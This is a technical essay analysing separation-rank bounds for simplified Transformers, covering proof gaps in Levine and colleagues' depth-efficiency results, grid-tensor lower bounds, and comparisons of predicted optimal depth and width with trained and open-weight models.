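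The entry count is lower than both published formulas up to depth 4, but higher than the power count from depth 5 on. At those depths we can't use it to confirm the power count, whose published formula has no complete proof. The counts differ greatly in realistic networks. At BERT-base's full depth of 12, the crossing count is about 10^768,000, the entry count about 10^115,000 and the power count about 10^4,700.

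For a fixed width, the entry count is still a polynomial in C, so the logarithm of the rank eventually grows at most linearly with depth, as Levine and colleagues concluded. But the degree of the polynomial is D, which grows with the square of the width, whereas the published degree is about 2d_x. Their argument therefore does not prove the limit of roughly 2d_x·L on the logarithm (in base 3), though the limit might still be true.

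### Residual connections

With a residual connection, y_i becomes x_i plus the attention result. The submitted version of *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) stated that the output matrix could absorb the added x_i. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that the sum now has a term of degree 1 and a term of degree 3, and no output matrix can turn the degree-3 term into both. The conference version bounds the residual network separately in its supplement.

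For shallow networks they work layer by layer. If every coordinate entering a layer has rank at most K, each product of three such coordinates has rank at most K³, and the layer adds up a limited number of these products. They use N·d_x⁴/H as the limit. With a residual connection around each layer, the output is a sum of L + 1 branches, of depths 0 to L, and they arrive at

sep ≤ L^L · (N·d_x⁴/H)^C

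They call the effect of residual connections insignificant. That is fair about how fast the bound grows with depth, because the exponent C doesn't change. But the bound itself becomes much larger. In the example, it goes from 12 to 5,000N at depth 1. The last step of the proof also contains a slip. It multiplies the numbers of branches together without cubing them at each layer, which makes the factor L^L smaller than the argument supports.

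N reappears only because the layer-by-layer method counts each position's contribution separately. The supplement also contains a version of the unrolling lemma for residual networks, in which the output is x_i plus a sum of chains of every length up to C. Applying the crossing count to these chains gives a bound T_L with

T_0 = 1 and T_L = T_(L−1) + (d_x + H) · T_(L−1)³

For the example, T_L is 13 at depth 1, 26,377 at depth 2 and about 2.2 × 10^14 at depth 3. Residual connections therefore at most roughly double the crossing count over these depths, and the bound again does not depend on N. The layer-by-layer method has the advantage of still working with a causal mask, because a masked position sums over at most N others.

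For deep networks, Levine and colleagues multiply the power count by C + 1, raising it to about 3.7 × 10^25 at depth 4. This proof reuses the grouping by powers, so it has the same gap. The entry count doesn't change and is still 2.9 × 10^18 at depth 4. Residual connections add terms with fewer than C entries of G, but the count already includes every monomial of lower degree on whichever side it uses.

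### Mistakes in using the bounds

The number of products in a sum can exceed the rank. In the example at depth 1, each of the two heads contributes one product that depends on A alone. Both products multiply the constant 1, so they merge, reducing the total from 12 to 11. For almost all weights, no further merging is possible and the rank is exactly 11. The gap can be much larger in deeper networks. At depth 3, the earlier network of width 1 with every weight equal to 1 has rank 14, while the crossing count gives 2^13 = 8,192 and the power count gives 378. The entry count with s = C gives C + 1, which is exact in this case. Setting all the output matrices to zero makes the rank 0 at any depth and width, but doesn't change any of the bounds.

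Comparing the upper bounds of two networks therefore doesn't reliably show which has the higher rank. If network 1 has an upper bound of 20,736 and network 2 has one of 10^14, network 2 could still have the lower rank. To show that network 1 cannot reproduce network 2, we need a lower bound on network 2's rank that exceeds the upper bound on network 1's. Levine and colleagues obtain the lower bound by a different method.

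The upper bounds hold for all weights, trained or not, as long as the network has the simplified form, while the lower bounds hold for "almost every" weight setting. Another NeurIPS reviewer reasonably doubted that "almost every" results apply to trained networks, since training may lead to one of the exceptions.

Another mistake is to calculate a value from the logarithmic version of the power count in the main theorem. To get the simple form 2d_x·L plus corrections, Levine and colleagues replace the multiset coefficient with a larger expression and assume that 3^L is greater than d_x. For the example at depth 4, the simplified version gives about 2.8 × 10^34, more than ten orders of magnitude above the full formula's 9.1 × 10^23. The simplified version is meant to show how the bound grows. For an actual number, it is better to use the full formula, or the entry count where that is lower.

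## Bounding separation rank from below with grid tensors

A lower bound of 20 on a separation rank means that no sum of 19 products equals the function, whatever one-sided functions the products contain. To prove such a bound, we evaluate the function at a finite set of inputs, arrange the values in a matrix and compute the matrix's rank, which is never higher than the separation rank. Levine and colleagues use this method to prove their lower bounds for the simplified Transformer. They also need an argument that extends the result from one convenient setting of the weights to almost all settings.

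### Turning a function into a matrix

The earlier proof that (x + y)² has separation rank 3 used this method. When x in group A and y in group B each take the values 0, 1 and 2, the function's values form a matrix with rows (0, 1, 4), (1, 4, 9) and (4, 9, 16). Its determinant is −8, so its rank is 3 and no sum of two products equals the function.

With only the values 0 and 1, the matrix would have two rows, so its rank could not give a lower bound above 2. Adding the value 3 doesn't improve the bound, because the new row, (9, 16, 25, 36), equals the first row minus 3 times the second plus 3 times the third.

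In a Transformer the input at each position is a vector, so we choose M template vectors instead of single values. We record the output for every way of assigning a template to each of the N positions. These outputs form the grid tensor, which has N indices and M^N entries. Matricization rearranges it into a matrix with one row for each assignment of templates to group A and one column for each assignment to group B. For a balanced partition, the matrix has M^(N/2) rows and M^(N/2) columns.

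The earlier example (x_1 + x_2)(x_3 + x_4) shows how the rank depends on the partition. With the templates 0 and 1, the grid tensor has 16 entries. If A contains x_1 and x_2, the rows of the matrix are (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 2, 4). All are multiples of (0, 1, 1, 2), so the rank is 1. If A contains x_1 and x_3, the rows are (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2, 4). Reversing their order gives a triangular matrix with 1s on the diagonal, so the rank is 4. The function therefore cannot be written as a sum of fewer than four products under that partition.

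### Why the matrix gives a lower bound

Claim 1 in Levine and colleagues' appendix states that for any number of templates and any choice of them,

rank of the matricized grid tensor ≤ sep(f; A, B)

If the separation rank is infinite, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise call it R, and write f as g_1(A)h_1(B) + … + g_R(A)h_R(B). For each r, list the values of g_r at all the grid settings of A in a column u_r, and the values of h_r at all the grid settings of B in a row v_r. The entry of the matrix for a given pair of settings is the sum of the corresponding entries of u_r times those of v_r, so the whole matrix is

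u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + … + u_Rv_R

A column times a row has rank at most 1, so the sum has rank at most R.

The proof doesn't depend on attention. *On the Ability of Graph Neural Networks to Model Interactions Between Vertices* (2022) proves the same inequality for any function of N vectors and any partition, balanced or not, and then applies it to graph networks. When a Transformer's inputs are tokens from a vocabulary, the templates must be tokens too, as in Levine and colleagues' work on in-context learning.

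If the separation rank R is finite, some grid has a matrix of rank R. In a shortest sum of products, the functions g_1, …, g_R of A are linearly independent, since otherwise we could merge terms and shorten the sum. We can therefore find R settings of A at which their values form an invertible R-by-R matrix. The same holds for B. Multiplying the two matrices gives an R-by-R part of the grid's matrix with rank R. Cohen and Shashua (2016) prove in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* that such settings exist for any linearly independent continuous functions.

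Finding a good grid for a particular network is harder, except when the output is linear in each input vector separately. In that case, the values at the unit vectors determine the whole function. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proves that for one class of networks, the separation rank equals the rank of a matrix made from the network's weights. The simplified Transformer is a polynomial of degree 3^L, so its values at the unit vectors don't determine the whole function.

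### From one setting of the weights to almost all

A grid gives a lower bound for one setting of the weights. To bound a whole architecture, Levine and colleagues use the fact that the simplified Transformer's output is also a polynomial in its weights, so once we fix the templates, every entry of the matrix is too. Their Claim 2 is that if the matrix has rank at least r for one setting of the weights, it has rank at least r for all settings except a set of measure zero, meaning one with no volume in the space of weight settings.

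A matrix has rank at least r exactly when at least one of its r-by-r minors is nonzero, where a minor is the determinant of the square matrix obtained by keeping r rows and r columns. At the setting we found, some minor is nonzero. That minor is a polynomial in the weights, and since it isn't the zero polynomial, it equals zero only on a set of measure zero. For all other weights, the rank is at least r.

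A network of width 1 and depth 1 has a minor short enough to write out. Let its weights be q, k, v and o, and its input be two tokens, x_1 and x_2. Its output at the first token is qkvo · x_1(x_1² + x_2²). Evaluating this at x_1 = 1, 2 and x_2 = 0, 1 gives the matrix with rows qkvo · (1, 2) and qkvo · (8, 10), whose determinant is −6(qkvo)². The matrix therefore has rank 2 unless one of the four weights is zero.

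Levine and colleagues sum the squares of all the minors instead of picking one. This works for real weights, but the weights they then use include complex numbers, whose squares can cancel. Using a single nonzero minor avoids this problem. It also proves the claim for real weights, because a polynomial that is nonzero at a complex point can't be zero at every real point.

Claim 2 doesn't hold in general for networks with ReLU, because their outputs are not polynomials in the weights. For these networks, a nonzero minor at one setting of the weights guarantees nonzero minors only at nearby settings. Cohen and Shashua found that the advantage of deep over shallow convolutional networks holds for almost all weights when the network multiplies its inputs together, but that the advantage is weaker with ReLU and max pooling.

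### A weight setting for attention

By Claims 1 and 2, one good choice of templates and weights is enough to establish the lower bound. Levine and colleagues choose them so that part of the matrix is easy to write down. The version below produces the same matrix using only real weights.

In the running example, with width 10 and two heads, each head has a block of five coordinates. We reserve two for numbers from group A and two for numbers from group B, and fix the fifth at 1. The two blocks together hold four numbers from each group. In general, the blocks hold d = (d_x − H)/2 numbers from each group.

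Let V be a matrix with d columns. Each row of V gives two templates: an A template, which holds the row in the A coordinates, and a B template, which holds it in the B coordinates. There is also a blank template, which contains only the 1s. One token in group A ranges over the A templates, one token in group B ranges over the B templates, and all other tokens stay blank. This selects a square submatrix of the full matrix, with one row and one column for each row of V, and its rank can't exceed the rank of the full matrix. Let a and b be the rows of V that the two tokens hold.

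In the first layer, every query and key depends only on a coordinate that equals 1, so all scores are 1 and every position receives the sum of all the tokens. After we scale the fifth coordinate of each block back to 1, every position holds the same vector, which contains both a and b.

In the second layer, each head's query takes the A numbers from its block and its key takes the B numbers, so the head's score is its share of the dot product a · b. The head multiplies its block by this score and sums over the N positions, which turns the 1 in the block into N times the score. Adding these numbers over the heads gives N(a · b).

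In the third layer, every query and every key reads that total, so each score is the square of N(a · b). The value supplies a third factor, and the total over the heads becomes a constant times (a · b)³. Each further layer cubes the power of a · b again. In the last layer, each head writes the number from its own block to the output coordinate we are studying, and the network adds them up. The output is

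constant · (a · b)^(3^(L−2))

Since a · b is an entry of VVᵀ, the selected part of the matrix is VVᵀ with every entry raised to the power 3^(L−2), times a constant. The exponent is 1 at depth 2, 3 at depth 3 and 9 at depth 4. The construction needs at least two layers.

In the published version, the first layer instead produces a + ib, where i is the square root of −1. If a and b have length 1, their squared lengths cancel, so the squares of the entries of a + ib sum to 2i(a · b). The last layer's matrices, as printed, keep only one head's share of this sum. Having all the heads write to the same output coordinate corrects the error and gives the stated result.

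### Raising every entry to a power

VVᵀ has rank at most d, which is only 4 in the example. Raising each entry to a power can increase the rank a great deal. Let V have two columns and the rows (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). The entries of VVᵀ are then 1 + ij, with i and j running from 0 to 3:

| VVᵀ | Each entry cubed |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 8, 27, 64 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 27, 125, 343 |
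| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 1, 64, 343, 1000 |

The matrix on the left has rank 2. The one on the right has rank 4, because its determinant is 1,296. This is the depth-3 matrix for a network with width 5 and one head.

The rank grows because (1 + ij)³ expands to 1 + 3ij + 3i²j² + i³j³, and each term is a function of i times a function of j. In general, expanding (a_1b_1 + … + a_db_d)^p gives one product for every way of writing p as an ordered sum of d non-negative integers. The number of ways is the multiset coefficient binom(d + p − 1, p), and raising each entry of a rank-d matrix to the power p gives a matrix of at most that rank. *Sets of unit vectors with small subset sums* (2012) quotes this bound as a lemma of Alon's.

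To reach the limit, V needs at least that many rows, and the products must be independent on them. Typical matrices satisfy the second condition. Damm and Dietrich (2022), in *Hadamard Powers and Kernel Perceptrons*, prove that for a typical n-by-m matrix of rank r, the rank after raising every entry to the power p is

min( binom(r + p − 1, p), n, m )

Levine and colleagues instead construct a suitable V explicitly. They give it one row for each way q = (q_1, …, q_d) of writing p as a sum, and fill that row with Ω^(q_1), …, Ω^(q_d) for some number Ω. The product with exponents k_1, …, k_d then has the value Ω^(q·k) on that row. Arrange these values in a square matrix with a row for each q and a column for each k. Its determinant is a polynomial in Ω. Each term of the determinant pairs every q with some k, and the power of Ω is the sum of the dot products q · k. This sum is largest when every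 q is paired with itself, and any other pairing gives a strictly smaller sum. The highest power of Ω therefore occurs only once and nothing can cancel it, so the determinant is nonzero for all but finitely many values of Ω. (They also scale each row of V to length 1, which doesn't change the rank.)

For almost all weights, then,

sep ≥ binom(d + p − 1, p), with d = (d_x − H)/2 and p = 3^(L−2)

In the running example d is 4, so the lower bound is binom(4, 1) = 4 at depth 2, binom(6, 3) = 20 at depth 3 and binom(12, 9) = 220 at depth 4.

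### How close the bounds are

The last two columns of this table repeat the upper bounds for the same network: the lower of the two published formulas and the count based on the entries of G.

| Depth | Lower bound | Published upper bound | Entry count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20,736 | 2,156 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.07 × 10^14 | 5.5 × 10^8 |
| 4 | 220 | 9.1 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^18 |

Levine and colleagues call their bounds tight because the two grow in the same way, even with a gap of more than twenty orders of magnitude between them. For a network much wider than 3^L, the lower bound grows with the width roughly like d_x^(3^(L−2)) and the upper bound like d_x^((3^L − 1)/2). At depth 4 the exponents are 9 and 40. Each added layer roughly triples both exponents, so the separation rank is doubly exponential in depth and polynomial in width whichever bound is closer to the truth. The logarithms of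 the bounds differ by a factor of about 4.5, so the bounds themselves can differ enormously.

For deep networks, the published theorem bounds the base-3 logarithm of the rank between about ½d_x·L and 2d_x·L, which differ by a factor of four. The upper bound comes from the power count, whose proof has a gap. If we use the entry count instead, the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with depth but not with width.

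Part of the gap comes from the weight setting. At depth 4, every term of the output multiplies 81 input numbers, but in the construction only 18 of them depend on a or b, and the other 63 are always 1. The bound of 4 at depth 2 is even lower than the exact rank at depth 1, which is 11 for almost all weights.

The bound improves if a and b share coordinates instead of using separate ones, so that each token has room for d_x − H numbers, and if all these vectors have length 1. After the first layer, every position holds a + b. If each head's query and key in the second layer both read that head's part of a + b, the total score is the squared length of a + b, which is 2 + 2(a · b). The output at depth L is then a constant times (2 + 2(a · b)) raised to the power 3^(L−2). Expanding the power gives a sum of entrywise powers of VVᵀ with positive coefficients. Each of these matrices is nonnegative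 definite, by a theorem of Schur's that Damm and Dietrich recall, and the rank of a sum of such matrices is at least the rank of each one. The rank is therefore at least the multiset coefficient of d_x − H and 3^(L−2), which is 8, 120 and 11,440 at depths 2, 3 and 4.

The improved lower bound of 11,440 at depth 4 exceeds the upper bound of 2,156 at depth 2. So for almost all weights of the depth-4 network, no depth-2 network of the same width can compute the same function. The weaker lower bound of 220 is too small to show this.

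The simplified logarithmic formula in the theorem for deep networks is much weaker than the multiset coefficient. At width 10 with two heads, its lower bound is below 1 at depths 3, 4 and 5, and therefore uninformative. At depth 6 it gives about 6, while the multiset coefficient is 95,284.

### Poor templates and rounding errors

A grid with too few templates gives a valid but weak bound. If V has 100 rows, the selected part of the matrix has rank at most 100, although the method can prove a lower bound of 220 at depth 4. The values of the templates matter as well as their number. In the network of width 1 with every weight equal to 1, the output is x_i times a power of the sum of all the squared inputs. With the templates 1 and −1, every square is 1, so the matrix has rank 1 at any depth, while the separation rank at depth 3 is 14.

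Templates of 0s and 1s have the same weakness, because 0 and 1 don't change when raised to a power. Damm and Dietrich show that if the rows of V are all the lists of n zeros and ones, the rank of VVᵀ with its entries raised to the power p is binom(n, 1) + … + binom(n, p) for p up to n, and 2^n − 1 for larger p. For n = 4, as in the running example, this gives 4, 14 and 15 at depths 2, 3 and 4 instead of 4, 20 and 220.

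A low rank on a grid therefore doesn't show that the separation rank is low, unless the templates determine the function everywhere else. Cohen and Shashua call templates "covering" if two functions with the same grid tensor are effectively identical, and argue that on the order of 100 templates are enough for natural images. Claim 1 holds for any templates, whether or not they are covering.

Computing the rank numerically can also give the wrong answer. For example, if a network has width 5, one head and depth 4, and the rows of V are (1, 0), (1, 0.01), (1, 0.02), …, (1, 0.09), then the entries of the 10-by-10 matrix are (1 + st)⁹, where s and t are the second numbers in the two rows. The matrix's exact rank is 10, but its smallest singular value is below 3 × 10^−30, while its largest is about 10. Standard software treats singular values below about 10^−14 as rounding errors here, so it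 reports a lower rank. If the cutoff is too small, rounding errors in a low-rank matrix look like extra nonzero singular values, and the software reports a rank that is too high. This error is worse, because the resulting lower bound may be false.

When the templates and weights are whole numbers, computing the rank exactly avoids rounding. Doing the arithmetic modulo a large prime also avoids it and takes less computation. The result may be lower than the true rank but is never higher, so it is a valid lower bound.

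A small change in a matrix can greatly change its rank, even when the rank is computed correctly. Damm and Dietrich also tried powers that aren't whole numbers, on the 7-by-7 matrix VVᵀ, where the rows of V are the nonzero lists of three 0s and 1s. VVᵀ has entries 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its rank is 3. They found that raising each entry to a power gives a singular matrix only for the powers 1 and 2. The power 1.01 therefore gives a matrix of rank 7, although no entry changes by more than 0.04. The approximate version of separation rank deals with this by allowing a chosen error.

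### Almost all weights and trained weights

"Almost all" refers to volume in the space of weights. It applies most directly to a network whose weights come from a continuous random distribution, as they roughly do before training. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, and any finite set of weight settings has measure zero, so Claim 2 does not strictly apply to stored weights. For random stored weights, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a bound instead. If we draw each weight independently and uniformly from a list of S numbers, a nonzero polynomial of degree D equals zero with probability at most D/S. At depth 4 each matrix entry has degree 160 in the weights, so a 220-by-220 minor has degree 35,200. With a list of 2^32 numbers, the probability that the minor is zero is below 1 in 100,000.

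Neither argument covers constrained weights. If all layers share the same weights, or many weights are fixed at zero to save computation, the allowed settings have measure zero in the full weight space. One then has to apply Claim 2 again with only the free weights as variables, and find a good setting among the allowed ones.

Training also doesn't choose weights at random. Razin studied gradient descent on products of matrices and on related networks that correspond to tensor factorizations, and found that it tends towards low-rank solutions even when nothing in the setup limits the rank. In matrix completion, for example, the task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. A product of two full-size matrices can fit the known entries in many ways, but training from small initial weights usually leads to a low-rank solution. These networks are not Transformers, and rank is defined differently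 for different architectures, so this doesn't show that trained Transformers have a low separation rank.

It does show how the lower bound could hold and still be misleading. Training that stops after finitely many steps may leave the weights just outside the exceptional set. Writing the function exactly as a sum of products would then take at least 220 terms, but a few of them might account for nearly all of its values.

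## What the bounds say about depth and width, and how trained models compare

In the simplified Transformer, each extra layer raises the separation rank enormously if the network is wide enough, and far less if it is not. Levine and colleagues proved bounds for the two cases in separate theorems, then trained ordinary Transformers and found a similar change. The width at which it happens grows exponentially with depth, as the theorems suggest, but the measured exponent is about 20 times smaller than the theoretical one.

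### The two theorems

The dividing line between the theorems is L = log_3(d_x), which is the same as a width of 3^L. Theorem 1 covers networks with fewer layers than this. For almost all weights,

3^(L−2) · (log_3(d_x − H) + 2 − L − log_3 2) ≤ log_3 sep ≤ ½(3^L − 1) · log_3(d_x + H)

where sep is the separation rank of one output coordinate under any balanced partition. Depth appears in an exponent on both sides, while width appears only inside a logarithm. The rank itself therefore grows double-exponentially with depth and polynomially with width.

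A network of width 1,024 with two heads has its threshold at 6.3 layers. Adding a sixth layer to a five-layer network of this width raises the lower bound on log_3 sep from 72 to 136 and the upper bound from 764 to 2,297. Doubling the width at five layers instead raises the bounds only to 89 and 840, although it quadruples the number of weights.

Theorem 2 covers networks with more than log_3(d_x) layers. For almost all weights,

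½ · d_x · L + corrections ≤ log_3 sep ≤ 2 · d_x · L + corrections

where the corrections grow like L and like d_x · log_3(d_x). (The upper bound comes from the power count, whose proof has the gap described earlier.) Doubling the depth now has the same effect on the main term as doubling the width. GPT-3's width puts its threshold at 8.6 layers, so a simplified network of its shape, with 96 layers, falls far inside this second regime.

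Depth and width contribute equally per doubling, but not per parameter. An ordinary Transformer has about 12 · L · d_x² parameters outside its vocabulary tables, so doubling the width quadruples that number, while doubling the depth only doubles it. With a fixed number of parameters P, the product d_x · L equals √(P · L/12), which still increases with depth. This doesn't prove that moderately deeper networks have an advantage, because the theorem's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of four. A deeper network would need more than 16 times as many layers for its lower bound to exceed the shallower network's upper bound. And if the rank actually grew as fast as the entry count allows, log_3 sep would be about ½ · d_x² · L, which depends only on the number of parameters, so adding depth at fixed P would not increase it.

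### What a shallower network would need

Corollary 1 follows from comparing the lower bound for a deep network with the upper bound for a shallow one. If the shallow network computes the same function, its upper bound can't be below the deep network's lower bound, so

log_3(d_shallow + H) ≥ 2 · 3^(L_deep − 2) · (log_3(d_deep − H) + 2 − L_deep − log_3 2) / (3^(L_shallow) − 1)

The required width is 3 raised to the power of the right-hand side, which roughly triples with each layer removed from the shallow network. For almost all weights of a six-layer network with width 1,024 and two heads, a three-layer network would need a width of at least 96,000 to match it, and a two-layer network about 10^16. The formula doesn't rule out a four-layer network of width 1,024, but the improved lower bound from the previous section narrowly does, because it requires a width of about 1,280.

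For networks much wider than 3^L, removing two layers requires roughly the square of the original width to compensate, removing three requires the sixth power, and removing four requires the eighteenth. The bounds are too far apart to show that removing a single layer requires any extra width.

Levine and colleagues write the requirement as w ∝ exp(exp(d)), where w is the ratio of the two widths and d is the ratio of the two depths. This describes the case where the shallow network stays at a fixed depth and the deep one gets deeper. If we instead fix the deep network and remove layers from the shallow one, the requirement can't grow without limit, because the shallow network must have at least one layer.

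Conversely, by Corollary 2, for a network with depth L well above log_3(d_x), there is a shallower network, wider by a moderate factor, that has a higher separation rank. If the shallower network is exactly at its own threshold, with depth equal to log_3 of its width, the multiset coefficient from the lower-bound proof makes its log_3 sep at least about 0.26 times its width. The deep network's log_3 sep is at most about 2 · d_x · L, so a width of 8 · d_x · L is enough for the shallower network to exceed it. If we use the entry count instead of the published upper bound, a width of about 2 · d_x² · L is enough, so the corollary holds despite the gap in the proof.

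The factor is moderate only compared with a double exponential. For a simplified network with GPT-3's shape, this calculation gives 15 layers and a width of about 9.4 million, which requires about 90,000 times as many parameters. A tighter calculation would probably give a smaller increase, but Corollary 2 still shouldn't be read as advice to replace layers with width.

### A higher rank is not enough to reproduce a function

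Corollary 1 shows that a narrow shallow network cannot compute the deep network's function. Corollary 2 shows only that a wider shallow network has a higher rank, which doesn't mean it can compute that function. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture, but do not prove, that a shallower network of polynomial size can exactly replicate a deeper one above the threshold.

The conjecture is false for the simplified network with arbitrary real inputs, because of the degree of the output rather than its rank. Every term of the output has degree 3^L at depth L, so doubling all the inputs multiplies the output by 8 at depth 1 and by 512 at depth 2, whatever the weights and width. So two networks of different depths can agree on all inputs only if both always output zero. Residual connections add terms of lower degree, but the highest degree is still 3^L for almost all weights, so they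 don't change the conclusion.

Corollary 1 is still useful because the degree argument only works for inputs that we can rescale freely. A language model only receives vectors from a finite vocabulary, and different polynomials can agree on a finite set of inputs. The rank argument still works on such a set if it includes suitable templates, because the lower-bound proof uses a finite grid. A version of the conjecture for finite vocabularies, or for approximate replication, could still be true.

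### Training networks of different shapes

Earlier in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a Transformer's loss depends on its number of parameters and hardly at all on its shape. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.) Their plot showed that depth helped among networks with up to six layers, but they grouped all deeper networks into a single curve. Levine and colleagues suspected that this grouping hid a transition that occurs at larger sizes in deeper networks.

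They trained ordinary Transformers, with softmax, ReLU and layer normalisation, at depths of 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 48. The widths ranged from 44 to 2,832 and the sizes from 10^6 to 6 × 10^8 parameters. Every network had two heads per layer and predicted the next token in text from Wikipedia, books and web pages. The vocabulary had only 2,000 entries, to keep the vocabulary tables a small fraction of the parameters. Training ran for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences of 128 tokens, about 65 billion tokens in all. To measure the noise, they trained 11 of the networks three times each and found that the test loss was stable to its third digit.

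They then compared networks of equal size but different depth: 6 layers against 12, 12 against 24, and 24 against 48. In each comparison, the deeper network had no advantage at small sizes and a clear advantage at large ones. The advantage appeared at larger sizes for deeper pairs. They had predicted this pattern, which contradicts the view that shape never matters beyond six layers.

In the comparisons of 12 layers with 24 and of 24 with 48, the deeper network did worse than the shallower one at small sizes. The theorems do not predict this, since they imply at most that extra depth stops helping. Levine and colleagues call the effect "width-efficiency" and leave its explanation to future work.

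However, it changed how they used their results. If a network can be too deep as well as too shallow, we can use the size at which one depth overtakes another to estimate the best depth at that size. The theory alone would justify a weaker reading, that the curve marks the depth beyond which there is little to gain.

### How well the transition matches the theory

For each depth, they looked for the width at which the network starts to lose to the next deeper one they had trained. They took the midpoint between the last width at which the two were indistinguishable and the first at which the shallower one was significantly worse. This gave five transition widths, for depths 6 to 30. They fitted the natural logarithm of the width by a straight line:

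ln d_x = 5.039 + 0.0555 · L

The fit has an R² of 0.998, so the line accounts for nearly all the variation among the five points.

| Depth | Measured transition width | Width from the fit | Theoretical threshold, 3^L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 214 ± 6 | 215 | 729 |
| 12 | 308 ± 12 | 300 | 531,441 |
| 18 | 436 ± 20 | 419 | 3.9 × 10^8 |
| 24 | 572 ± 12 | 585 | 2.8 × 10^11 |
| 30 | 824 ± 16 | 816 | 2.1 × 10^14 |

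Levine and colleagues describe this as a "qualitative and quantitative match" to their predictions. I don't think the second adjective is justified.

The theoretical slope is ln 3, or about 1.10 per layer, which is 20 times the fitted slope. Each extra layer triples the transition width in the theory but adds about 6% to it in the trained networks. At depth 12, the theoretical threshold is 531,441, while the trained networks transition near 300. An unknown constant in front of 3^L wouldn't explain the difference in slope, because it would multiply all the widths by the same factor and leave the slope at ln 3.

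Levine and colleagues let both the intercept and the slope vary freely, so the high R² is evidence that the relation is exponential, but not that it is the exponential in the theorems. The evidence for an exponential relation is fairly good, because a straight line and a power of the depth both fit the five widths badly.

Only the six widest six-layer networks in the experiments have a width above 3^L, so Theorem 2 covers all the others. The theorems establish no clear advantage for depth in that regime, yet it includes the networks a few hundred wide in which 24 layers clearly beat 12. The experiments therefore confirm that the useful depth increases with width, and that the relation looks exponential between 6 and 30 layers, but they don't confirm the tripling at each layer, which is the mechanism behind both theorems.

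### The forecasts for GPT-3 and a trillion parameters

Combining the fit with the parameter count gives the size at which each depth is supposed to be best:

P(L) = 12 · L · exp(2 · (5.039 + 0.0555 · L))

GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, but the fit gives about 1.17 trillion parameters for that depth. Levine and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was too deep for its size and should have had 80 layers and a width of about 13,500. They judged the smaller GPT-3 models too shallow. The version with 6.7 billion parameters has 32 layers, while the fit gives 54. For a trillion parameters, they projected a depth of 95 and a width of 30,100.

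These were forecasts from 2020, based on networks thousands of times smaller. Levine and colleagues put the uncertainty in the best size for 100 layers at 20%, but this covers only the error in the two coefficients and assumes that the curve stays exponential. A quadratic curve fits the five transition widths somewhat less well, but the error bars don't rule it out. At 95 layers, the quadratic gives a width of about 6,100, compared with 30,100 for the exponential.

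The next table compares the forecast with open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026. The depths of the models up to 27 billion parameters come from *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026), and those of the two largest come from *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Parameters | Actual depth | Depth from the 2020 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
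| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | 32 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 32 | 56 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 32 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 48 | 59 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 40 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 64 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 80 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 126 | 87 |

The smaller models are shallower than the forecast and the largest is much deeper, as in the GPT-3 family. Llama 70B comes close in width too, at 8,192 against a forecast of about 8,900. Developers evidently didn't switch to growing models mainly in width after 100 billion parameters. In *Gemstones* (2025), McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues plotted the shapes of many industry models and found that most have roughly the same ratio of width to depth.

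Developers did not follow the forecast, but this doesn't show that it was wrong, since nobody trained a 405-billion-parameter Llama with 87 layers for comparison. Developers also care about speed. McLeish and colleagues trained 22 shapes with up to two billion parameters and found that deeper models reach a lower loss for the same amount of arithmetic but take considerably longer to train with common open-source software, because hardware can't process successive layers at the same time. That may be why many of the smaller models are shallower than the fit implies they should be. The trillion-parameter forecast is even harder to check, because many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

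### Later experiments on the best shape

Controlled comparisons are better evidence, but they disagree. McLeish and colleagues call the literature on shape "somewhat inconclusive", and the studies published since then have not settled the question.

Dey and colleagues found the result that best supports the logarithmic rule. They trained models of seven to ten shapes at each of three sizes, with the number of training tokens proportional to the number of parameters. The best shapes were 16 layers with a width of 512, 24 layers with a width of 1,024, and 32 layers with a width of 1,984. The ratio of width to depth rises from 32 to 62, and they note that Levine and colleagues had predicted this. Across the three shapes, width grows close to exponentially with depth, and its natural logarithm rises by about 0.085 per layer. That slope is nearer to the fitted 0.0555 than to ln 3, although three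 points from a coarse grid can't establish the form of a curve.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for a constant ratio instead. They model the part of the loss that depends on shape as c_m/d_x + c_ℓ/L, where c_m and c_ℓ are constants. Minimising this with L · d_x² held fixed gives

d_x / L = c_m / (2 · c_ℓ)

at every size. They estimated the constants from published losses of the Chinchilla models, a family that DeepMind trained in 2022, and got a ratio of about 64.

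The form of the depth term comes from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026). The logarithmic rule of Levine and colleagues would follow if the depth-limited part of the loss fell exponentially with depth. But Liu and colleagues argue that the loss at the best shape would then not be a clean power of the number of parameters, whereas researchers usually find that it is. In their fit to about 200 Chinchilla results, the depth term fell as L to the power −1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3. This supports a power law, but the exponent is the least certain of the three they fitted for width, depth and data.

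Here are the depths that the two rules recommend, next to the best depths in the experiments of Dey and colleagues:

| Parameters | Exponential fit of 2020 | Constant ratio of 64 | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 300 million | 32 | 18 | 24 |
| 1.5 billion | 43 | 31 | 32 |
| 1 trillion | 95 | 273 | not tested |

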